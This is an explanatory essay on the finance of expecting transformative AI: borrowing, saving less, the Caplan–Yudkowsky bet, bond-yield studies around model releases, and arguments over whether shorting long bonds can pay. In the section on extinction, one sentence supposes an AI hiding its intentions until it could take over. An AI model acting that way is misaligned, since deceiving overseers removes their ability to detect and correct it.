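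In *On AI and Interest Rates*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) describes locking in a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021. He says he has made more from it than from all his other income since then. AI was not his main reason for the decision, but it made him keener and led him to borrow more. With inflation at 2.1%, a 2.5% mortgage has a real cost of only 0.4%, so by the formula, anyone with an r₀ of 2% should have taken it even if h was zero.

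A borrower who took out a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage at 2.5% at the end of 2021, for example, still owes about $352,000 after five years. At today's mortgage rate of 7.21%, the remaining payments are worth about $219,000, so the borrower is about $133,000 better off than someone who owes the same amount at that rate. But the bank has no reason to accept $219,000 to settle the debt. The borrower collects the gain slowly, by making low payments for another 25 years and earning more on their savings than the loan costs.

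Most people take out a mortgage to buy a house, which complicates the bet. Higher real interest rates tend to lower house prices, so a buyer who is right about rates may gain on the loan and lose on the house. The loan also goes toward the house, so it leaves the buyer no extra money to spend. A homeowner who wants only the loan can borrow against the house they already own, and a buyer can make a smaller down payment and keep the difference.

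An ordinary mortgage also requires payments from the first month. On a $400,000 loan at 7.21%, the payment is $2,718 a month. After ten years the borrower has paid $326,000 and still owes $345,000. If the borrower discounts future payments at 2% above inflation, the loan is worthwhile only if debts stop mattering within about 17 years, because after that the payments already made are worth more than the amount borrowed.

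*Doom loans*, a blog post on this kind of borrowing, considers balloon loans, in which the borrower pays the principal and all the interest at the end. This suits someone who expects AI to arrive before the end date, because they pay nothing until then. But the lender gets nothing back from a borrower who goes bankrupt before that date, so most such loans are mortgages on land, and fewer banks offer them than used to. A borrower who is wrong about when AI will arrive would owe about $3.5 million after 30 years on a $400,000 balloon loan at 7.21%, or $1.9 million in today's money.

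### Unsecured loans and saving less

An unsecured loan doesn't directly put the borrower's home at risk, but it costs much more and usually has to be repaid within a few years. At 12% interest, h has to be at least 7.6% a year, which compounds to about one chance in three over five years. Few people who worry about AI put the probability that high, and those who do may have trouble borrowing a large sum without collateral or a business plan.

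Saving less is simpler than taking out a loan. Someone who spends $10,000 that they would otherwise have put into inflation-linked bonds has in effect borrowed from their future self at 3.31%. This route involves no lender's margin or credit check, so it needs the lowest h in the table. For the same reason, people who already have savings in bonds should spend those before considering a loan.

The downside is that people will be poorer in old age if AI doesn't arrive. A 40-year-old who stops saving $10,000 a year for ten years will have about $190,000 less at 65, in today's money, at a real return of 3.31%. People also can't raise more this way than they have saved or would have saved.

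### Borrowing to fund philanthropy

Chow and colleagues mainly propose that philanthropists borrow to fund work such as AI safety research, though they acknowledge that people could also spend the money on "wild parties". They call the philanthropic borrowing "impatient philanthropy", a play on the economist Philip Trammell's idea of patient philanthropy. Trammell argued that donors who value the future as much as the present should often invest their money and give it away much later.

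Under the break-even formula, a donor who doesn't discount the future (r₀ = 0) and has an h of zero should save, not borrow, at any positive real rate. If h is 5%, the same donor should borrow at any real rate below 5.3%. Chow and colleagues advise only that donors who expect AI sooner than the market does shouldn't use the market's interest rate when deciding how quickly to spend.

Philanthropists arguably have a better case for borrowing than households do. Each extra dollar a person spends on themselves in a year benefits them less, but a large donor can spend millions on research before running out of good projects. Money for AI safety is also worth much more before transformative AI arrives than after. The donor would have to repay the loan if the research succeeded in preventing extinction, but that is a weak reason not to make the grant.

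For a foundation with an endowment, the obvious first step is to spend it faster, for the same reason that households should use their savings first. A charity that lives on donations has little collateral to offer a bank, but it could perhaps borrow from another donor. Someone who cares mainly about global health could give to AI safety now, in exchange for a promise that the AI safety donor will give a larger sum to global health in 2035 if the world is still recognisable. Both would expect to gain, and the lender might be more flexible than a bank if the borrower struggled to repay. But the promise would still be a debt, and the lender would have to trust the borrower for a long time.

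### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan have already made a small loan of this kind, which they called a bet. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has warned for many years that AI could kill everyone, a worry that Caplan, an economist, considers fanciful. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. The world doesn't count as ended if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface.

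Paying the pessimist first solves the usual problem with betting on extinction, which is that the winner can't collect. The money doubles in real terms over almost 13 years, so the interest rate is:

2^(1/12.96) − 1 = 5.5%

Caplan gives the same figure. He saw the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money without Yudkowsky. With r₀ = 2%, Yudkowsky would break even if he put the chance of AI ending the world before 2030 at 35%.

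The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. It is financially the same as a loan, but it also puts both sides' views on public record.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan is very weak evidence of the probability he actually assigns to the world ending. He wrote in comments on the bet that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to exploit this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival, and he warned that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the date. The sum is also too small to matter much to either of them. Another commenter noted that the 5.5% rate has to cover the risk that Yudkowsky doesn't pay.

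Nearly a decade later, Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a similar deal with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here at the start of 2030. Since the money now doubles in less than four years, the real interest rate is at least 19%. Colbourn breaks even only if the chance of the world ending before 2030 is nearly one in two. He is paying more than three times the real interest rate on a mortgage, so the bet makes most sense as a public statement.

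### Why borrowers might regret it

Caplan added that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively, and that they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom within a few years. According to the formula, someone who puts the chance of extinction within three years at 90% should accept a real interest rate of about 120%, which is far higher than credit card rates.

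The argument is much weaker against people with more moderate views. A 20% chance within ten years is about 2.2% a year, which is too low to justify a mortgage at current rates, so they can take the risk seriously and still not borrow.

Even people who should borrow by this calculation can't borrow very much, because mortgage lenders look at income. A traditional rule of thumb limits payments to 28% of it. On a salary of $100,000, that allows a loan of about $343,000 at 7.21%, compared with about $591,000 at 2.5%. The rise in rates since 2021 has therefore reduced how much people can borrow, as well as making the loan more expensive.

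A more serious problem is that the borrower may lose their job to AI before AI makes debts irrelevant. The formula assumes that repaying a dollar is equally painful in every future in which the debt still matters. But there could be years in which AI has replaced many workers, growth is well below explosive levels, and banks are still collecting payments. Someone who has no income in those years because they lost their job might value each dollar three times as much as they do today.

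Suppose again that h is 5% a year. If there is also a 2.5% chance of ending the year in that position, the average cost of repaying a dollar is:

0.05 × 0 + 0.025 × 3 + 0.925 × 1 = 1

The two risks cancel out exactly, and the highest rate worth paying falls from 7.4% back to 2%. If job loss is any more likely than that, the prospect of AI is a reason to borrow less. This seems to me the strongest objection to the idea, because the people who expect AI soonest often expect it to automate their own work first.

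Mowshowitz, who likes cheap long-term loans, also warns that having money available could be extremely valuable when things are changing quickly. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* models a race in which people who expect transformative AI save more and consume less now to be better placed when it arrives.

Taking on debts that one doesn't expect to repay also raises an ethical question. If everyone dies, the lender loses nothing they could have used, and if everyone becomes rich, the borrower can easily repay. The difficulty arises if AI doesn't arrive and the borrower has spent the money. A borrower with enough income or assets to repay bears the loss, but one who was counting on bankruptcy passes it on to the lender, and indirectly to other borrowers, who pay higher rates to cover such losses. Caplan knew why the other side of his bet wanted his money, but a borrower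 who lied to a bank about their income or the purpose of the loan would be committing fraud, whatever they believed about AI.

An honest borrower who sees a 60% chance of doom before a loan falls due still needs to be able to repay it in the other 40% of cases. They can therefore safely borrow only about as much as a careful person with no views on AI could.

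## Whether faster AI progress raises or lowers bond yields

A short seller of long bonds needs yields to rise, whereas someone who borrows and spends the money can ignore later changes in yields. Even if AI turns out to be transformative, for yields to rise, other investors must respond to signs of progress by selling long bonds, as the Ramsey rule implies they should. Yet long-term yields have tended to fall when leading AI companies have released new models.

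### Yields around model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They added up the daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, then did the same with 30 days on either side. The windows start before the release because news leaks, and outside testers had OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, a week before the public did. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap, and they used a regression that divides each day's change among all the releases near it.

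Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the drop. A short position in 30-year Treasuries with a duration of 14.6 loses about 1.5% when yields fall by 0.1 points, which equals ten months' worth of carry.

Bond yields move for many reasons, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two kinds of placebo test to see how easily chance could produce such a result. In the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real dates in each calendar year, and checked how often these gave a change as large as the real one. In the time-shift test, they kept the real dates but moved the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The time-shift test allows for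 labs timing their releases in response to each other, but it required dropping every release after 7 July 2025.

They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the forecasting website Metaculus, where users predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the p-values, corrected for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields.

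| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases is significant at the 5% level in only one of four tests, and in neither of the 30-day tests. The evidence is much stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, which account for most of the fall in yields. Yields also tended to fall more over the 15-day windows when forecasts moved further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for the 30-year Treasury and 0.59 for the 20-year, but this relationship is no longer significant over 30 days.

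The 13 "bad" releases didn't raise yields, although bad news ought to if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that these releases weren't bad news. The probability that Metaculus users gave to human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly around them too, by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

The direction of the result holds when any three dates are left out, and at long maturities the good-news releases still stand out when the placebo dates are Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions. But neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use, moved consistently around the same releases. Nvidia's lack of a consistent response would be odd if news about AI had moved government bonds for weeks.

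PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, got a similar result from a cruder calculation. It tracked the real interest rate that markets imply for the five-year period starting five years ahead. This rate rose by about one percentage point between January 2023 and mid-2026, but it fell by a total of about one point on the 43 days with major model releases.

### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in these studies are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained model private and sells access to it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It covers 24 closed and 23 open releases up to August 2025. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points, whereas after an open release it had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The effect is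 close to zero when both kinds of release are combined.

A short seller would have lost roughly 2% to 2.5% around the average closed release and made about 2% around the average open one. The rise in yields around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. Its p-values are between 0.04 and 0.08, and in some of Björkegren's checks it is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is more robust.

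It is unclear why the licence matters so much. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, or that investors associate them with higher growth or a higher risk of extinction. The release dates might also coincide with other market movements. A model's quality, its distance from the frontier and its country of origin don't explain the pattern. Changes in the Metaculus forecast don't explain it either, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that the forecast mattered a great deal. When they added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which both publish their models' weights, yields still fell around the dates when forecasts moved earlier, though the result was less statistically significant.

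In a market that uses available information well, yields should keep falling around model releases only if the news keeps surprising investors in the same direction, and most investors have no reason to expect that. But someone who shorts bonds because of AI does expect it, since the trade is a bet that AI will progress faster than other people think. If Andrews and Farboodi are right that faster progress lowers yields, this investor should expect to lose money each time a new model is better than the market expected.

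According to Björkegren, the estimates in an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, or 0.75 points a year. If yields kept falling at that rate and nothing else moved them, a short position would lose about 12% a year, plus 1.8% in carry. To break even, the investor would need about a 30% chance each year that yields jump by three points, compared with 5% if yields otherwise stand still. If open and closed releases together have no effect on yields, the required chance is again 5%.

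### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest version of the theory treats the whole economy as a single household. Under that assumption, the average release in Andrews and Farboodi's sample either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, which Andrews and Farboodi call surprisingly large. It would mean that investors became far more pessimistic about growth, or far more confident that nothing extreme would happen, during three years of rapid progress. Several other explanations allow yields to fall while expected growth rises.

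**The people who buy bonds may not share in the growth.** The Ramsey rule depends on consumption growth among the people whose trading sets bond prices. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 11% a year, but most of the gains go to shareholders. Households that mainly hold safe assets lose their wages and expect to consume 1% less each year. With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 11% for everyone would give a real rate of 12%. For these households, the rule gives 1% − 1% = 0%, because they expect to be poorer later and are willing to save at a zero real return.

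The economist Caleb Maresca has built a full model along these lines. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields fall only a little, but they fall at every maturity, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. Under these assumptions, a short seller of bonds always loses the carry and a bit more every year, while someone with the same beliefs about AI who owns shares does extremely well.

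**Rich people save more of their income.** In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI takes over tasks from workers, so that income moves to the owners of capital. These owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

R = ρ / (1 + θW)

W is the owners' wealth and θ measures how much they value having it. If ρ is 4% and θW is 0.5, the interest rate is 2.7%. If their wealth then doubles, the rate falls to 2% because they have so much more money to invest.

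In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) reach a similar result by looking at workers' income. Workers spend most of what they earn, so when automation reduces their share of income, total spending may weaken and the central bank may have to cut rates to prevent a slump. Lower short-term rates would raise the cost of holding a short position, which would hurt a short seller even if long yields didn't move.

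**Faster growth would make government debt safer.** Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer this explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter The Two Cents. When the economy grows faster, so does tax revenue, but most government spending doesn't. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth would instead leave more money to pay bondholders and give them less reason to fear inflation or default.

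They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully took it into account. The calculation already allows for the real interest rate to rise with growth. A 0.7-point fall in yields would cost someone short 30-year Treasuries about 11%.

That is a huge effect for such a small change in growth, and it depends on the distant future. In the same calculation, the government runs deficits over the next 30 years with a present value of $12.5 trillion, so the entire value of its debt rests on surpluses after 2055. The paper also warns that Congress might give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s. PIMCO adds that the argument leaves out higher welfare spending, which seems likely if AI puts many people out of work.

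The market evidence on this explanation is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around model releases. But the US is more likely to inflate its debt away than to default on it, and such insurance doesn't cover inflation. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the compensation investors want for locking up their money. One would expect that premium to fall if investors had become less worried about the government's finances.

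This channel can't keep growing with AI's effect on the economy. If its effect on yields scaled in proportion, one extra point of growth would lower them by seven points, to well below zero. Once investors consider the debt safe, it can't get much safer, but under the Ramsey rule, each further point of expected growth raises the real rate. Modestly good news about AI could therefore lower yields even if explosive growth would raise them.

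PIMCO's preferred explanation is that households worried about losing their jobs to AI save more as a precaution and put the money into safe assets such as Treasuries. This is similar to the uncertainty term in the Ramsey rule, which Andrews and Farboodi looked for in their data. Uncertainty about long-run growth should lower interest rates more at longer horizons, but they found almost no such pattern. However, their test treats everyone as one household, so it could easily miss the fears of particular groups of workers.

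Yields also depend on the kind of disaster investors fear. Fear of extinction raises yields, while fear of a crisis that leaves people alive but poorer lowers them, because a guaranteed payment would be worth more in such a crisis.

### Why AI might still raise them

Besides the Ramsey logic, the main argument for higher yields is that companies borrow to build the data centres and power stations that AI needs. They compete for savings with the government and other borrowers, so interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that human-level AI could plausibly raise investment by 5% or more of US GDP within a fairly short time, and that savings wouldn't keep up.

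Some of this borrowing is already under way. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put capital spending at an annual rate of $750 billion to $850 billion in June and expected it to approach $1 trillion in 2027. Much of the debt is long-term, which matters for long bonds in particular. The Dallas Fed article *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) points out that even some floating-rate loans add to the supply of long-term debt, because the parties use swaps to convert them to fixed rates.

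This effect probably has a limit. AI companies' bonds raise Treasury yields most when investors treat the two as close substitutes. According to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), investors have demanded a larger premium over Treasury yields on many big technology companies' bonds since borrowing picked up in autumn 2025, so the bonds have become less like Treasuries.

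In Caballero's model, an AI boom first raises the interest rate and later lowers it. During the boom, optimistic investors pay high prices for AI companies, the companies invest, and the rate rises. Once the capital is in place and its owners are rich, the rate settles below its level before the boom. If the optimism fades too early, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it started. In either case, a short seller would need to close the position before the boom ends.

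It may not be enough to get the timing right. A 30-year yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the next 30 years, plus a premium for risk. Suppose they expect AI to raise short-term rates by two points for five years of building, and then to lower them by one point for the remaining 25 years. The average changes by:

(5 × 2 − 25 × 1) / 30 = −0.5 percentage points

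The two-year yield would rise by two percentage points while the 30-year yield fell by half a point. Long bonds would then be the wrong ones to short. If investors instead expected the boom's high rates to last, long yields would rise too.

Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) also presents a model in which interest rates rise sharply before transformative AI arrives. When AI takes over all human work in the model, each household receives a share of the income from that work based on how much capital it owns at the time. Capital therefore carries a claim on AI's future earnings that bonds lack, so bonds have to pay much more to attract buyers. One-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when households don't compete for this wealth.

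One economist has built two reasonable models of the same event. Someone shorting long bonds would make a very large profit in one and slowly lose money in the other. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about who ends up owning the AI and who holds the bonds. These assumptions have little to do with when AI arrives.

### The AI scare of October 2026

On 15 October 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.10 percentage points to 5.43% and the 10-year by 0.09 points to 5.10%, even though two reports had shown higher inflation than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. That week the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had just estimated that data-centre operators would need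 $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn healthy returns, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

Anyone short 30-year Treasuries lost about 1.5% that day, as much as they would have lost around a typical release in Andrews and Farboodi's study, but this time the news about AI was bad. Investors may have expected less investment and slower growth, as Yardeni thinks, or they may have sold risky AI debt and bought Treasuries instead. We can't tell which from a single day, and commentators can nearly always find a reason for a move in bond prices afterwards.

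Still, the episode fits the investment-demand account well. If borrowing for data centres has helped push yields up, doubts about data centres should bring them down. Shorting long bonds is then partly a bet that the building boom will continue. The boom could end even if models keep improving quickly, because the companies that paid for the data centres could fail to earn their money back.

### What each account means for a short seller

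| Account | Effect on long-term yields | Result for a short position |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey logic | Rise once investors expect explosive growth or extinction | Large gain, whenever that happens |
| Competition for wealth (Maresca, 2025) | Short-term rates rise before AI arrives; long yields rise if investors expect a long wait | Possible gain in the years before AI |
| Investment demand | Rise while companies borrow to build | Gain during the boom, loss when it ends |
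| Saving by capital owners (Caballero) | May rise during the boom, then fall | Gain only if closed in time |
| Safer government finances | Fall when investors expect slightly faster growth | Early loss, which explosive growth could reverse |
| Precaution and flight to safety | Fall when people fear for their jobs or investments | Loss during scares, perhaps temporary |
| Bondholders left out of the growth (Maresca, 2026) | Fall slightly at all maturities | Small but lasting loss |

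Several of these effects could occur at once. The fiscal and precautionary effects require only a modest change in what people expect from AI, while the Ramsey effect becomes large only when many investors take explosive growth or extinction seriously. Yields might therefore fall for several years and then rise steeply. If the 30-year yield went from 5.5% to 4.5% and then to 7.5%, a short seller who held on throughout would first be down 16% but end up about 24% ahead, before carry. Someone who used futures to short five times their capital would lose more than four-fifths of it before yields began to rise.

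## What the profit is worth if it arrives after the transition, or never

If yields eventually rise steeply, the short seller makes money, but the value of that money depends on when it arrives. The profit is worth nothing if bond prices collapse on the day AI kills everyone, and very little if they collapse after AI has made everyone 20 times richer, because people that rich gain little from extra money.

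Yudkowsky, who took the other side of Caplan's first bet, raised this objection in comments on the 2023 post. An Effective Altruism Forum user called Jakob developed it in a separate post that April. Both accept that people who expect extinction or abundance have less reason to save, but they deny that such people can profit by trading bonds.

### Why the last trader gets nothing

Markets usually anticipate events because the traders who see them coming make money once everyone else finds out. Someone who knows that a drug trial will succeed can buy the company's shares, wait for the results and sell. Yudkowsky pointed out that traders who foresee extinction can't profit after it happens, because nobody is left to admit that they were right. They could profit before an asteroid strike, because astronomers could agree on the asteroid's path years ahead and bond prices could adjust while people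 were still alive. He thought it very unlikely that the world would reach similar agreement about AI two years before AI killed everyone.

He also imagined a bond trader who takes the danger seriously and wonders whether other traders will follow. If 10% of them notice alarming news about AI, and 10% of those come across the argument that AI could kill everyone, only 1% have a reason to act. Those traders will realise that they might lose their jobs if they were wrong, and that they would not be alive to benefit if they were right.

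Jakob's version uses backward induction, which means reasoning from the last date to the present. The example is a machine that pays $100 on a known date, plus fair compensation for the wait, to anyone who puts in $1. Patient investors would pay about $99 for it today. But if the machine pays out the day after transformative AI arrives, the $100 will be worthless to whoever owns it then, so nobody would buy it the day before. Anyone who bought it two days before would have no one to sell it to, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing today, even to people who know exactly what it will pay.

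Suppose a few traders betting against long bonds know that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2034, while everyone else expects life to go on as usual.

1. A trader who shorts bonds in December 2034 needs prices to fall before the end of the month. Ordinary investors see no reason to sell, and informed traders have no time left to profit from a later fall. Prices stay where they are.
2. A trader who shorts in November needs prices to fall in November or December. December is ruled out, and the other informed traders face the same problem in November, so they don't sell either.
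3. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to today.

Informed people can still sell bonds they already own and spend the money, which pushes prices down a little. But Jakob argued that even very rich people can't spend enough to matter. He put the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more. If 1,000 billionaires each spent an extra $1 billion in a year, that would be 0.2% of $500 trillion. He thought something like tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates reacted.

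The induction breaks down if ordinary investors change their minds early enough. Jakob concluded that the short seller needs most savers to realise that AI is near while there is still time to enjoy the profit, and to decide that their savings will matter less to them as a result. The trade is therefore a bet on repricing rather than on AI itself, so a short seller could get rich from a false alarm that frightened savers for six months, but not from a real takeover that nobody saw coming.

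Chow and his co-authors replied in the comments that this objection would rule out every bet against a wrong price, since all such bets depend on other people changing their minds. They do, but in most cases people are eventually convinced by the event itself. Someone who shorts a fraudulent company can wait for it to go bankrupt, but a bond trader who expects extinction has to hope that the rest of the market will accept the argument beforehand. Borrowing to spend avoids the problem because the borrower gets the money first.

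### Weighing each dollar

Finance theory has a standard way to handle money that is worth more in some futures than in others. In the general form that Andrews and Farboodi use, an asset's price is the expected value of its payoff multiplied by a stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value a dollar in each future state of the world compared with a dollar today. For one investor who considers a few possible states, this becomes:

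value = sum over states of (probability × payoff × marginal value of money)

The marginal value of money is how much one more dollar is worth to its owner in a given state of the world. Here, a dollar today has a value of 1.

Economists normally assume that this value is always above zero. Otherwise, an investor could pay nothing for a claim that sometimes pays out. Andrews and Farboodi consider two exceptions, extinction and a post-scarcity economy in which everyone can consume as much as they like. A claim that pays only in those cases should cost nothing, and nobody has a reason to want it.

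The usual formulas make a dollar infinitely valuable to someone who consumes nothing, so the mathematics of extinction needs some care. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) notes that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero. AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline, and treating this consumption as zero was one of their mistakes. His model's price formulas give extinction no weight.

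The table applies the valuation to an invented example. The payoffs are per dollar invested.

| State | Probability | Payoff | Marginal value of money | Contribution to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early repricing | 25% | +1.5 | 1 | +0.375 |
| Abundance first | 25% | +1.5 | 0.05 | +0.019 |
| Extinction first | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No transition | 40% | −0.4 | 1 | −0.160 |

The investor makes an average of $0.59 per dollar invested, which falls to 0.23 when each dollar is weighted by its usefulness. The trade still looks attractive, but nearly all of that weighted value comes from the first state.

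If 15 percentage points of probability move from early repricing to abundance first, making their probabilities 10% and 40%, the expected profit is still $0.59, but the value drops to 0.02. The investor is as confident as before that AI will arrive and that bond prices will fall, and has only changed their view of which is likely to come first. If the 15 points go to extinction first instead, the value is 0.01.

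The example's payoffs are similar to those of TTT, the triple-leveraged inverse fund. TTT would return about 162% in a fairly quick repricing and lose between 53% and 78% after ten years of unchanged yields. The example is therefore favorable to the trade in the state where AI never arrives. If the loss in that state were 78%, the original value of 0.23 would fall to 0.08.

### How sudden the transition would have to be

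Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had anticipated part of the objection. In their post, they acknowledged that the trade fails if unaligned AI wipes out humanity overnight, before the market corrects. They argued that expecting this requires believing both that the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be extremely fast, and that the forces that normally make markets efficient are very weak. Someone who expects several years of faster growth or visible harm before extinction should also expect bond investors to notice.

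This is a good reply in the case of abundance, because people don't become rich overnight even when growth is explosive. If σ = 1 in the Ramsey rule, a dollar is worth 5% as much to someone once they consume 20 times as much as they do today. At a growth rate of 30% a year, consumption takes more than 11 years to rise that far. The next table shows how quickly the marginal value of money falls once such growth begins.

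| Years of growth at 30% | Marginal value of money if σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Governments publish growth figures every quarter, so investors would have to ignore the fastest growth in history for many years before the short seller's profit became almost worthless. If they repriced bonds after one year, the profit would keep about three-quarters of its usefulness when σ = 1. Using this weight of 0.77 in the example instead of 0.05 raises the trade's value from 0.23 to 0.50. The weight of 0.05 makes sense mainly if wealth arrives in one enormous jump or if bond yields fail to respond to growth.

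Extinction is a harder case because money could keep its full value until the day it becomes worthless, so the usefulness of the profit depends on how much warning people get. A few years of rapid growth, or an AI disaster that doesn't kill everyone, could make yields rise in time. One commenter on the 2023 post thought growth and danger would probably increase together before any takeover. But if an AI hid its intentions until it could take over, investors might see only a useful product.

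As for the second belief, it is hard to maintain that bond investors pay no attention to AI, because Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell around the releases of major models. Chow and colleagues considered a market that never notices AI, but short sellers also lose if the market notices and responds with lower yields until it is too late.

Investors can also know about the danger without trading on it. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Investors still bought the shares the following month. They may have thought the risk was small, dismissed the warning as legal boilerplate, or planned to sell long before the risk mattered.

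### When nobody knows the date

Backward induction starts from a last day that all informed traders know. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so in practice there is no such day. For a short seller, there is always some chance that bonds will reprice next month and some chance that the transition will come first.

Let q be the probability each year that other investors reprice bonds, and h the probability that a transition makes money worthless first. As in the earlier break-even calculation, a short position gains 32% if yields jump by three percentage points and loses 1.8% in a year when nothing happens. In a transition, neither gains nor losses matter.

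The trader may also have to set aside cash. Let K be the amount, as a share of the position, that the trader would otherwise have spent, and suppose that the interest on it is just enough to make up for an ordinary wait. With probability h, this cash becomes worthless before the trader can use it. The trade breaks even when:

0.32q − 0.018(1 − q − h) = hK

With h = 5%, the required probability of repricing is:

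| Cash set aside (K) | Yearly probability of repricing needed |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| One-fifth of the position | 8.0% |
| As much as the position | 19.9% |

Without any risk of a transition, the break-even point would be 5.3%. If the trade requires no extra saving, the chance of a transition therefore lowers the break-even point only slightly, because a transition also ends the yearly costs. But that chance does reduce the trader's total expected profit. If q and h are both 5%, the transition comes before the repricing about half the time.

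Jakob's complaint that the bet ties up money until the money is worthless applies fully in the last row, where other investors have to be about four times as likely to change their minds in any year as AI is to arrive. Traders can reduce K by using futures, which require less cash but can force them out of the position after a bad month. They can also use savings they would keep anyway, such as a pension in case AI never comes, because tying up that money isn't really a cost of the trade.

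The trade still depends on other people changing their minds. But because the date is unknown, it is an ordinary gamble on timing, and the induction no longer proves that nobody should take it.

### Whether money would still matter

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, disputed the premise that savings lose their value in a reply to Jakob. He said he knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it, and that they gave some weight to futures in which society isn't completely overturned and people keep their property. He also said that governments racing to build AI would need chips and talented people, so they would have reason to make credible promises to reward whoever supplied them.

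Jakob largely agreed. The post had adopted Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI to show that their conclusion failed even under that definition, which Jakob didn't consider realistic. OpenAI takes no firm position on the question. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* describes a notice in which the company warned potential investors that the use of money after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hard to predict. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI still raised money at a valuation of $300 billion.

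Some writers even expect wealth to matter more after the transition. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will make human effort less important relative to capital such as factories and data centres. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that a business owner who keeps buying machines today eventually needs more workers to run them, which raises wages and limits how much capital can earn. If robots can do all the work, this limit disappears. Trammell concludes that, without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the transition, or to their heirs, and in particular to those who saved most and invested for the highest long-run returns.

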